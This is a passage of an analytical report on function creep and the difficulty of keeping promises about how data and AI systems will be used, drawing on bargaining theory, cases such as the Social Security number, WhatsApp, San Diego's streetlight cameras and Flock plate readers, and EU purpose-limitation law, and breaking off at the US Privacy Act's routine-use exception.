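# Keeping Promises About How AI Systems and Their Data Will Be Used

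## What function creep is, and why promises about future use are hard to keep

Governments and companies that introduce a database or an AI system often promise to use it only for certain purposes. In 2020 Singapore's government assured residents that data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing app, would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. A use commitment is a public promise about how data or an AI system will be used. Function creep is the gradual spread of a system or dataset beyond its original uses, in a way that is hard to notice and open to dispute.

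Scholars of surveillance and technology regulation have mostly studied function creep itself. Why people break promises they meant to keep is an older question, and the best-known answers come from economics and bargaining theory.

### Koops's definition

For years, writers used the term "function creep" without defining it. Bert-Jaap Koops, a professor of regulation and technology at Tilburg University, noted that hundreds of publications a year complained of function creep but nobody had written a paper on the concept. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) proposes defining it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". The definition is dense, and its terms are easier to understand starting from the end.

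A system's "proper activity" is what it is supposed to do, which is usually much less than what it can do. A system has a proper activity only if someone has decided its purpose, and a use commitment is one way to do that publicly. The term "data-processing system" includes police registers as well as machine-learning models, but excludes technology that handles no data.

"Transformative" means a change of kind, so more records or faster searches would not be enough. The prescription drug monitoring programs of US states, which are databases of patients' prescriptions, are a fair example. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* recounts that they began as tools for prescribers and gained national connections between pharmacy boards, and that state laws then opened them to law enforcement. In many jurisdictions they now work as criminal-investigation databases. The records did not change,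 but using a patient's history to investigate a crime is quite different from using it to decide what to prescribe.

The word "imperceptibly" in Koops's definition is awkward because it seems to require secrecy, and the state laws that let the police into the prescription databases were public and explicit. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) takes Koops's concept to mean expansion "without an explicit decision", which looks too strict, since it would exclude this case. Koops's own summary, in the announcement of a talk (Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*), is that people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion. Each step can be lawful and on the record while nobody debates how much the use has changed overall. The change is "therewith contestable" because the people it affects can fairly demand afterwards the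 debate that never took place.

The same point separates creep from innovation. Both give a system new functions, but an innovator presents the function as new and lets others judge it, whereas in creep the new function is taken for a continuation of the old one. Creep is therefore distinct from harm. If a government openly proposes a bad new use and wins the vote, it has made bad policy, but this isn't creep. A useful function introduced without notice under an old purpose is still creep. Koops also observed that "creep" has connotations of stealth and uncanniness. The word is pejorative, and people who use it are demanding a debate, but using it doesn't settle that debate in their favor.

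One kind of change, drift, fits the definition of function creep poorly or not at all. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* distinguishes creep, where a system starts to do more than its designers intended, from drift, where it keeps its overall role but steadily favours one side of it. For example, a welfare agency's software might go on assessing claimants while the emphasis moves from supporting them to controlling them. That shift would not break a promise worded in terms of the software's purpose.

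### Is repurposing the exception?

Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, thinks the standard view is backwards. *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, argues that engineers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is their "modus operandi" rather than an aberration. A model that finds tents in satellite images can estimate the population of a camp, and nothing in the model limits who uses the estimate or why. Mark Andrejevic had made a similar point in the book *Infoglut*. In a passage that Carrigan (2015) quoted in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, Andrejevic wrote that the techniques that measure credit risk and detect fraud also serve counter-terrorism, which makes repurposing "all but irresistible".

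Kornweitz's main case comes from Syria. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE, which local partners help to fill. When the programme announced a partnership with Palantir, a US data-analytics and defence firm, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to SCOPE data. The workers had reason to fear retribution even though the system's activity had not changed. Kornweitz concludes that a definition tied to what a system does will miss harms that come from what it might do.

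This is a bigger problem for Koops's remedy than for the definition, which allows for creep being common, since a change can be routine and still go unacknowledged. The remedy, as Kornweitz reports it, is to assess a system's functioning regularly, discuss possible creep, and then either justify the change or make it more acceptable. That depends heavily on the goodwill of people who may want the new use. Kornweitz also asks whose norms decide what a system's purpose is, and suggests that creep can be put to good use. The example is a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which found that an algorithm for scoring patients' health risks rated Black patients healthier than equally sick white patients because it used past spending as a stand-in for need. Calling that study function creep seems a stretch, because the researchers openly did something new with the system's output and the system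 itself went on as before.

In the Syrian case, the World Food Programme's assurance may well have been true, but the workers had no way to rely on it.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it could not break it, would lose something by breaking it, or would be seen to break it. The idea owes much to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is the limit. Saying so achieves little. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and must forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000, any higher price would cost them over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The limit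 is then real, and the seller can only accept or refuse the offer.

Schelling was writing about how to get a better price, but his reasoning also applies to an agency that wants people to hand over their data, and so do the weaknesses he found. The seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a developer and a customer who have agreed on limits by contract can agree to drop them, and the people whom the limits protect may have no say. Schelling noted that pledging one's reputation works only if both the original promise and the eventual conduct become known. His short 1993 retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalls that ancient enemies addressed the same problem by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass.

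Someone who makes a promise in good faith may later want to get out of it, because the plan that is best at the outset stops being best once other people have acted on it. Economists call this time inconsistency, and *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains it. In the paper's simplest example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people were certain that the government would never build levees, they wouldn't build there. But they know that once the houses exist, it will make sense for the government to protect them, so they build the houses and the government then builds the levees.

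In the formal version, the government chooses a policy in each of two periods, π₁ and then π₂, and the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂. The public's first decision, x₁, depends partly on the policy it expects later, π₂. By the second period x₁ has already been made, so a government choosing the best π₂ at that point ignores the effect of π₂ on x₁, which the best plan at the outset would take into account. The two choices of π₂ are the same only if that effect is zero, or if changes in x₁ don't affect social welfare, either directly or through x₂.

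Now let x₁ be the decision to install a contact-tracing app, and π₂ the later rule on police access. Before launch, a strict rule is valuable because it persuades people to install the app. A year later, the data exist, a detective wants them for a murder investigation, and the strict rule appears to hinder the investigation without bringing any benefit. This can happen even if everyone who made the promise was sincere. Kydland and Prescott assumed a shared social objective and policymakers who consider the entire future, and the problem still arose, because no mechanism made later policymakers take into account how their choices affected earlier expectations. Function creep usually happens in worse conditions, because people disagree about the objective and the official who wants the data may never have made the promise.

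Governments do sometimes keep such promises. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to refuse the patent and let everyone copy it, but few would seriously propose this because it would discourage the next inventor. Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow rules. The Nobel Prize's public summary of their work, *Business Cycles and Time-consistent Economic Policy* (2004), notes that rules that are difficult to change leave little room for unexpected events. Later research on monetary policy therefore turned to institutions, and several countries, including New Zealand, Sweden and Britain, delegated these decisions to independent central bankers with a set objective.

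### An illustration in numbers

A small model shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration, and its numbers measure nothing. Let G be what the maker of a promise would gain from the new use, and c the cost of making that use possible. Let p be the chance that somebody notices, L the legal penalty in that event, and R the value of the trust lost. Breaking the promise brings in G and costs c for certain, plus L + R with probability p. A maker who cares only about these quantities therefore keeps the promise when

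c + p(L + R) > G.

The promise holds when p, the probability of exposure, is above (G − c)/(L + R). With G = 30, c = 2 and L + R = 50, that threshold is 28/50, or 0.56, so the promise holds only if exposure is more likely than not. The table varies one or two quantities at a time.

| Situation | G | c | L + R | Promise holds if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch, with little to gain | 10 | 2 | 50 | 0.16 |
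| Later, with more to gain | 30 | 2 | 50 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a heavier penalty | 30 | 2 | 100 | 0.28 |
| The same, with a costly technical barrier | 30 | 25 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Barrier in place, but the gain doubles | 60 | 25 | 50 | 0.70 |

The top two rows show a simple example of time inconsistency. If p stays at 0.3, the maker is sincere at launch but later breaks the promise, even though only G has changed.

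Law raises L, but because p multiplies L, a severe penalty deters little if nobody is likely to find out. A maker that can change the law can also lower L. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on tracing AI agents in China to the people behind them, concedes that legal process restrains a tracing authority only while the range of admissible legal instruments stays narrow.

Publicity raises p and also lets people see that a commitment exists. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models a game in which players can adopt an AI that commits them to moral conduct. The commitment remains credible enough to be worth adopting if the AI's restriction occasionally fails, but adoption collapses sooner if other players sometimes cannot see which AI a player has chosen. The game is far removed from privacy law, but the result suggests that a visible promise that occasionally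 fails can be worth more than a firm one that people cannot observe.

Technical design raises c. According to *Resistance Technologies* (2025), privacy engineers aim to build a system's essential features without enabling later repurposing. For instance, an app that keeps contact records on each user's phone gives the police no central store to search. Because c is outside the bracket in the inequality, it deters even a maker who expects never to be caught. But a barrier that costs 25 to remove will not stop somebody who stands to gain 60, as the last row of the table shows.

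Independent control instead takes the decision away from whoever gains G. Schelling's example was a purchasing agent who had authority to pay $16,000 and no more, and whose board could not meet again for months. The inequality no longer describes the choice when the controller has no share in G, but the controller must actually be independent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* treats collusion between the tracing authority and a platform as a residual risk that the technical architecture cannot prevent.

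### Promises about data and promises about capabilities

So far the promises have mostly concerned data, meaning a named set of records collected for a stated reason and open to certain people. Such a promise is comparatively easy to write down. Breaking it involves a specific event, such as a query or a copy, which a well-kept access log may show. Whoever made the promise can also remove the temptation to break it by deleting the records.

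A capability promise concerns what an AI system will do, or what its maker will let others do with it. For example, a developer might promise that its system will not help select military targets. Such a promise is manageable for a narrow system, since software that reads number plates does little else until somebody rebuilds it. But a general-purpose system carries out a very wide range of tasks on written instruction. Its maker cannot list all the uses to exclude, and a customer can create a new one by typing a new request. In terms of the model above, c is close to zero from the start.

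Checking is harder too. Summarising intercepted messages is the same operation whether the reader is a translator or a targeting officer, so an inspector who saw only the model's output could not tell a permitted use from a forbidden one. The inspector would have to know the purpose, which the customer may have good reason to keep private. Tests can show that a model will do a certain thing, but they cannot prove that no wording of a request would ever get it to do so.

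One possible answer is to build the promise into the model's own behaviour. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States might guarantee that its AI systems are unable or unwilling to help it trample on other states. Developers cannot yet steer AI behaviour reliably, and a guarantee about one system gives little assurance about its successors, which that system may help to build. The paper tentatively proposes a further guarantee, that a system will assist with AI development only in ways that preserve the original limits, but predicts that this will be even harder to achieve. Locking in a promise across generations would also deliberately suppress the ability to modify an AI system's goals, which many researchers regard as a safeguard against accidents. The same technique could lock in badly chosen or malicious principles.

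## How assurances have eroded: five documented cases

The five cases below run from punch cards in the 1930s to AI cameras in 2026. Each account starts with the assurance, then covers who wanted to go beyond it, what changed, who noticed and what followed.

### The Social Security number

In 1936 the US government began giving workers a nine-digit number so that it could record their earnings and calculate their pensions. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), a history from the Social Security Administration's research office, describes this as the number's sole original purpose. Many workers wanted to know what would happen to the details on their application forms. The Social Security Board assured them that it would keep the information confidential and show it only to officials who needed it for their duties under the Social Security Act. In June 1937 the Board turned this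 pledge into its first regulation.

The pledge protected the information on the form but did not limit who could use the number. State unemployment agencies identified workers by it almost from the start, and some employers preferred applicants who already had one. In 1943 President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use it whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. Most agencies took years to comply, but computers made a single number for each person much more useful.

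Most of the growth came while the card carried a disclaimer. According to The Verge Today, the agency added the words "For Social Security purposes, not for identification" in 1946 and dropped them in a 1972 redesign. In between, the Civil Service Commission adopted the number for federal employees (1961), the Internal Revenue Service for tax reporting (1962) and the Defense Department for military personnel (1969). From 1970 banks had to collect it from all their customers. The disclaimer didn't forbid anyone to use the number, but it was accurate, since nothing on the card could prove who was holding it. In 1938 a wallet manufacturer printed a secretary's real number on a sample card, and in 1943 her number was being used by 5,755 people as their own.

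In 1971 a task force at the Social Security Administration advised the agency to do nothing to promote the Social Security number as an identifier. In 1973 its parent department concluded that a national identifier was undesirable and that the number was unsuitable as one. Congress responded with the Privacy Act of 1974. As Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Social Security Number Basics* (2019) explains, the act requires an agency asking for the number to tell people whether they have to give it, under what authority the agency is asking, and how it will use the number. In 1976 Congress let states demand the number for driver's licences. Later laws extended its use to school lunch applications, blood donors and death certificates.

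By 2004 an estimated 42 million Medicare cards displayed the full Social Security number, which had become a key tool for identity thieves. In 1999 Congress reversed a few of its requirements to use the number, and a 2008 executive order lifted Roosevelt's requirement that federal agencies use it. By then nearly every legal resident had a number, and dozens of other rules still required it.

### DAMD, Denmark's general-practice database

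Large health databases can help people make better decisions about treatment and administration. DAMD, a Danish database of general practice data, began in 2003 and had collapsed by 2015. In *The Dark Side of Successful Data Intensive Projects*, Aaen and Nielsen (2018) attribute the collapse to high expectations, which attracted a surge of new stakeholders and features.

*The dark side of data ecosystems* (Aaen, Nielsen and Carugati, 2022) later described three mechanisms. Function creep gives the data new uses, stakeholder creep brings in more interested parties, and data creep expands the data themselves. These could reinforce one another. For example, a new partner might ask a question that requires collecting new information, and the fuller database might then attract another partner. A promise could thus be broken through a series of requests that may each be reasonable, without anyone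 deciding to break it.

Aaen and colleagues argue that the qualities people value in data, such as their volume and the ability of many parties to reuse them indefinitely, also make deviant uses possible. In DAMD, those uses undermined the legitimacy of the whole project, so Denmark lost the database's original function as well as the new uses.

### WhatsApp and Facebook

In August 2014 Facebook notified the European Commission, which reviews large mergers in the EU, that it planned to buy the messaging service WhatsApp. In the notification form, and again when the Commission asked for more information, Facebook said it would be unable to match the two services' user accounts automatically and reliably. This was a stronger assurance than a promise not to match them. The Commission cleared the purchase that October.

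WhatsApp's new owner, Facebook, wanted to do more with users' data. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced terms that made it possible to link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities. MediaLaws, a media-law site, gives the purpose as advertising and marketing. People had signed up with an independent messaging company, but a different company was now using their details for its own business.

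The Commission noticed because the new terms contradicted what Facebook had told it. It sent formal objections in December 2016 and fined Facebook €110 million in May 2017. The European Commission's press release *Mergers* (2017) reports that the matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff knew this. In the previous section's model, Facebook had reported a high cost, c, for a use that was within reach. The Commission called the breach at least negligent.

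The penalty was for misleading a regulator, and the Commission stressed that it was unrelated to privacy or data protection. The Commission did not withdraw its approval of the purchase, because the false answer had not affected the outcome. In 2014 it had also examined the deal on the assumption that Facebook could match users, and had found no threat to competition. The linking of accounts was left to other authorities.

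### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016, San Diego's Environmental Services Department asked the city council to approve streetlights with sensors, which would save energy and gather data on traffic and parking. General Electric offered to finance them with a $30 million loan that the city would repay from lower energy bills. Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet, later reported that the hearings lasted a few minutes and that council members asked mostly about the interest rate and maintenance. One page in their packet listed "Surveillance" and "Gun Shot Detection" alongside "Parking" as available data services. Nobody asked about that page when the council considered the plan, but Councilman Chris Cate remembered the surveillance capabilities coming up at a briefing with city staff. He also remembered an assurance there that the police could not get the raw video, which another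 company held.

The police had not asked for the cameras and took well over a year to realise that the lights contained any, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune history republished by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras. In mid-2018, after a homicide in the Gaslamp district, police leaders asked for access to the video. City Hall agreed without a council vote, and officers were soon using it in dozens of investigations. The police department wrote its own rules for using the video and posted them the following March. In a fact sheet, the City of San Diego (2019) told residents that the sensors overwrote their video every five days and that police could request it only for serious crimes.

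Cate and another councilman who had voted for the lights learned from a reporter that the police had access to the video. Both thought it could be useful under proper oversight, and it later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man. But in 2020 the police used the system to watch Black Lives Matter protests. Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance* argues that the city's contracts had pointed to such uses from the start, and that no watchdog existed to warn about them. Cities Today reports that in September 2020 the mayor had the cameras switched off until the city had rules for them.

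The council passed those rules in 2022. The ordinance requires every surveillance technology to go through community engagement, review by a privacy advisory board and a council vote, and the council reviews its approvals every year. Police use of streetlight cameras had begun without a proposal that the council could refuse. In August 2023, five years later, the police openly asked for 500 streetlight cameras with licence-plate readers, and the council agreed. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) called this the first major approval under the ordinance.

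The argument over purpose soon returned. *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (City of San Diego, 2023), the police announcement of the vote, described the approved purpose as investigating and solving crimes. In 2026 it emerged that internal affairs officers had used the plate readers in six staff misconduct inquiries. In one inquiry, investigators tracked an officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he allegedly had an inappropriate relationship. The department replied that its policy did not limit use to criminal investigations.

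Two council members who had backed the readers in the 2025 review then turned against them, as a third had in October. On 16 November 2026 the council voted 7–0 to stop using the readers. NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reports a 5–2 vote against the streetlight cameras, while KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) calls both decisions unanimous. The city is having the stored data deleted, except what officers had already saved as evidence.

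### Flock's licence-plate cameras

San Diego's plate readers came from Flock Safety, a company whose cameras photograph every passing car. AI software turns the pictures into text in a central database, which police can search by plate number, colour or bumper sticker. Each customer can keep its data to itself or share it with named agencies, statewide or nationwide.

Many towns adopted Flock's cameras as a local tool against crimes such as carjacking. Some places had also promised limits. Illinois law bans using plate-reader data for immigration enforcement, and Washington state bars its police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. Before the city council in Lynnwood, Washington, approved the cameras, the police made it promises that immigration searches later contradicted, according to local reporting collected by the campaign site DeFlock Lynnwood. Flock's chief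 executive insisted in June 2025 that sharing was "a local decision".

Federal immigration agencies and police forces in other states wanted the data. The evidence comes from Flock's logs, which record the reason users must type in for each search. In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local officers were running searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The records came from Danville, Illinois, and Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide* counted more than 4,000 immigration-related searches in about eleven months. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate ‘Immigration Protest’ With AI-Camera System* reported that a California police force logged one search as "immigration protest". In Texas, an officer looking for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy searched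 cameras nationwide, including some in Washington, and entered the reason as "had an abortion, search for female".

The most detailed study is the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). Its researchers requested records from 48 Washington agencies and found three routes to the data:

- At least eight agencies had switched on direct sharing with the US Border Patrol (the "front door").
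- The Border Patrol had searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it (the "back door").
- Officers with legitimate access had run searches on behalf of federal immigration agencies (the "side door").

How the back door opened is still unclear. Flock customers can turn on a "national lookup" setting by ticking one box, but the records did not show which departments had done so. The police chief of SeaTac, another Washington city, described the feature to the council as a way to follow a suspected crime across state lines (Sinclair, 2025). That is a sensible reason to turn it on, and a department could easily do so without thinking about immigration.

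Flock offered its customers monthly audits of outside searches, but some never looked at them. The city of Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had no audit records because it had never run the reports. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident discovered that 459 outside agencies had made 1.6 million searches of the city's cameras. The city then cancelled its $87,500 contract, according to *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026).

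Flock changed its system after Colorado journalists found in August 2025 that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, had accessed data that its owners had not meant to share. Flock acknowledged an undisclosed pilot programme and admitted that it had "communicated poorly". It put federal users in a separate category and excluded them from statewide and nationwide lookups. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that people could still work around these controls, and many users enter reasons as vague as "investigation". 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* later described such a workaround, through a state agency that protects endangered species. By then, Flock was publicly saying that it did not work with ICE. That may be true of the company's own dealings, but drivers' data can still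 reach ICE through others.

ABC7 Los Angeles' *Opponents and privacy advocates react after LAPD ends its contract with Flock* (2026) reported that the Los Angeles police ended their contract in July 2026 while they reviewed concerns about data. The campaign group Secure Justice counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026 alone. This loss of trust had not yet stopped the company from growing. In TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026), Flock replied that new city contracts were outpacing non-renewals by about ten to one.

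### Six recurring causes

The table shows which causes appear in which case. A dash means that the case offers no clear evidence of that cause.

| Cause | Social Security number | DAMD | WhatsApp | San Diego | Flock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data keeps its value | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| New parties gain access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An emergency supplies a reason | – | – | – | Yes | Partly |
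| Control changes hands | Partly | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| The original wording was vague | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| No one had the job of watching | Partly | – | – | Yes | Yes |

New parties gained access in all five cases, usually because data that had served one purpose were still valuable for another. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) describes the same pattern elsewhere, in which courts create records to process cases and companies then turn those records into background reports and risk scores for profit. Among the five cases, San Diego is a partial exception, because its video lasted only five days. The camera network there stayed valuable because deleting old video did not limit its ability to supply new footage whenever a detective needed it.

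Emergencies mattered less than one might expect. The San Diego case involved a homicide, which is an emergency only on a small scale, and in the Flock case a federal deportation campaign raised demand for data that police were already sharing. The Social Security number spread mainly because it was convenient to use a number that nearly everybody already had. Pandemic data may well be an exception.

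WhatsApp is the clearest example of control changing hands. In three other cases, the formal owner stayed the same but others made the important decisions. The Social Security Board made the confidentiality pledge, but presidents and Congress decided who would use the number. San Diego's sustainability department ran the streetlights, but its rules let the police chief choose who could view the video. Dave Maass of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said that San Diego's system was "only as good as who happens to be in office today". Washington's cities kept their own Flock settings, but a new federal administration wanted the data for different purposes.

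Vague wording made it hard to say when anyone had broken a promise. A city that approves cameras to "solve crimes" can argue for months about whether a staff inquiry counts. Facebook's statement about matching accounts was specific enough for a regulator to check, and the WhatsApp case was the only one of the five to end in a fine.

Oversight also requires someone to read the records and have the power to act on them. Flock's logs recorded the searches, but in several cities nobody read them until outsiders asked. Two official reviews examined the spread of the Social Security number and warned against it, but neither had the power to stop it.

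### The missing cases

All five cases are on record because something went wrong and somebody found out. Regulators and newspapers have no reason to document an agency that keeps a promise for thirty years. Undiscovered breaches are missing too, and function creep is by definition hard to notice. The cases can therefore show how promises erode, but not how often, or whether the public record overstates or understates the frequency.

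A few of the sources contain something closer to a rate. In the Washington study, the Border Patrol had searched the data of at least 17 agencies, while the logs of at least six others contained no such searches. These searches were clearly common in that group, but the agencies that handed over their records may not be typical. Counting only Border Patrol searches also misses other immigration searches. Lynnwood's log contained no Border Patrol searches, but two other outside agencies had searched its cameras for immigration purposes.

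Cancellations are no better as a guide. Only 214 places have dropped Flock, while the company says more than 5,000 communities use its products. A city that stayed with Flock may have kept its promises, broken them without anyone noticing, or decided it didn't mind that they were broken. On the night San Diego's council ended the use of plate readers, it also renewed dozens of other police surveillance technologies, which attracted far less attention.

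The same gap weakens the list of causes. Vague wording appears in three of these five failures, but it explains very little if it is just as common in promises that governments and companies kept. To find out, researchers would have to list promises when people make them and follow every one, including those that never make the news.

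## The view that only binding law holds

Of the five assurances, only Facebook's statement about WhatsApp ended in a fine, and Facebook had made it to a regulator with the power to punish false answers. People who trust only binding law think these two facts are connected. They argue that a promise its maker can withdraw at will is only a forecast of the maker's own behaviour. The forecast may be honest, but nobody can do anything about it if it turns out wrong. In their view, a promise worth relying on creates a duty to someone who can enforce it.

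In 1913 the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished claims from immunities. A person has a claim if somebody owes them a duty, and an immunity if nobody else has the power to change their legal position. A use commitment needs both. Users with only a claim can sue a company for breaking its privacy policy, but the company can avoid the next lawsuit by rewriting the policy.

### Purpose limitation in the EU

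Purpose limitation is the legal rule that an organisation may not use personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it stated when collecting them. In the EU the rule comes from Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR; *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). An organisation must settle and state its purposes by the time it collects the data. Article 6(4) lists five factors for judging whether a later use is compatible.

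The rule applies even to changes that many companies would consider trivial. In April 2018 a server failed at Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, and the company copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but kept the copy for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker accessed it and told the company. Hungary's regulator fined Digi about €248,000. In *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU treated even copying data into a new database as further processing. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles*, the Court concluded that a company may do this if the new use is compatible with the original purpose. It also ruled that the company may not keep the copy longer than the tests require.

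Suppose a software company has kept logs of its customers' support chats since 2022 to resolve their problems, and in 2026 it wants to train a model on them. Under guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL's *Ensuring the lawfulness of the data processing* (2024), the company needs no compatibility test if it told customers about this use when it collected the chats, if they consent, or if a law provides for the new use. The guidance treats scientific research and statistics as compatible under certain conditions, but training a model is not "statistics" merely because machine learning uses statistical techniques. If none of this applies, the company must weigh the five factors. The table does so for two possible models. Its entries are illustrative judgments, and a regulator might disagree with them.

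| Factor | A model that sends each chat to the right support team | A general-purpose model sold to other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, since both help to resolve customers' problems | Weak |
| Context and reasonable expectations | Customers would probably expect it | Few customers would expect it |
| Nature of the data | Chats may include payment or health details | The same |
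| Consequences for customers | A chat goes to the wrong team | The model may reveal a customer's details to strangers |
| Safeguards | The company can remove names and keep the model in-house | Removing names helps, but outsiders can query the model |

The routing model probably passes and the general-purpose model probably fails. But Article 6(4) doesn't weight the factors, and its list of them is open-ended. The law firm Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that satisfying even one factor may be enough. On that generous reading, a company could justify the general-purpose model by replacing names and other identifiers in the chats with codes (pseudonymisation).

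A compatible use still has to meet other conditions. CNIL expects the company to tell its customers and to identify a valid legal basis for the training. The second requirement appears to conflict with recital 50 of the GDPR, under which a compatible use needs no separate legal basis. The most likely basis is "legitimate interest" under Article 6(1)(f), which requires weighing the company's interest against the customers' rights.

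The test's main weakness is that the company that wants the data carries it out. A regulator may examine the result years later, or never. The rule also protects old data better than new data. A company that starts collecting chats in 2027 can state from the outset that it will use them to train AI, so it has no change of purpose to justify.

### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers are reconsidering parts of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A new article, 88c, would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they develop AI with personal data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities replied, in the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, that companies could already do so in some cases and that the article was unnecessary.

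The Council, which represents the member states, has since changed its mind. A compromise text of 15 April opposed the article, and Agence Europe ran the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Six months later the member states adopted a version of the article as Article 88bis in their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. Germany's main complaint concerned trade secrets.

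None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions must negotiate a common text. Ströbele Romero (2026) writes in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October.

Observers disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The campaign group noyb brings privacy cases across Europe and argues in *AI* that companies could use everything they have collected over decades "with virtually no restrictions", because the text presumes that their interest prevails. Cornelißen (2026) reads the article more narrowly in *Daten-Omnibus*, arguing that companies would still have to weigh their interest against people's rights and that people could still object. Sensitive data such as health details could be present in training data only incidentally,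 and a company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's output.

Having a legal basis also does not make an incompatible use compatible, because the two are separate requirements. If they remain separate, the software company would still have to apply the Article 6(4) test to its old support chats. But a law that names AI development as a legitimate interest would probably also lead regulators to apply that test more leniently.

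Two less prominent changes could matter as much. Cornelißen reports that pseudonymised data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind them. The software company might then give pseudonymised chats to an outside developer, and the GDPR would not apply to that developer as long as it could not identify the customers. In April, a draft from the Council of the EU also proposed to confirm that reusing data for scientific research needs no compatibility test. The draft would define research by criteria such as independence and contribution to the public interest, so a company could not simply call its product development research.

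Britain has already widened its exceptions. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations skip the usual compatibility assessment under new conditions. These include detecting crime, a use San Diego residents had not expected of their streetlights. A minister can add more conditions by regulation.

A company therefore cannot remove a protection set by statute, though the legislature can. The protection is still useful, because a company can revise its own terms in an afternoon, whereas the Council's reversal took place in front of journalists, regulators and campaigners and still needs the agreement of two other institutions.

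### Large fines, small odds

A duty also needs somebody to enforce it. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) analysed official statistics and found that only 1.3% of cases before European data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. In Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, the figure was 0.26%. Ireland's fines are rare but very large, and they have totalled €4.04 billion since May 2018, the most of any country in DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey 2026* (2026).

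The first section's model shows why that is a problem. The largest fine for breaching purpose limitation is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is higher. If the chance of a fine were 1.3%, even the maximum fine would cost a large company an average of 0.05% of its turnover, so the company would profit from breaking the rule whenever it gained more than that. The real chance of a fine for a serious breach is surely much higher, because the 1.3% includes complaints about matters such as unanswered letters.

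*Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), found that data protection authorities blame weak enforcement on a shortage of money and staff. noyb is sceptical, because the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant rise in fines. In noyb's survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said that fines against other organisations influenced compliance at their own. This suggests that a few more fines could have a wide effect, though the survey recorded opinions rather than behaviour.

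People can also go to court themselves under the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that they must show they suffered damage, but that the damage need not be serious.

### The Privacy Act's "routine use" exception

The US Privacy Act of 1974 bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record to anyone, including another agency, without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The most flexible exception is for a "routine use", meaning a disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record.

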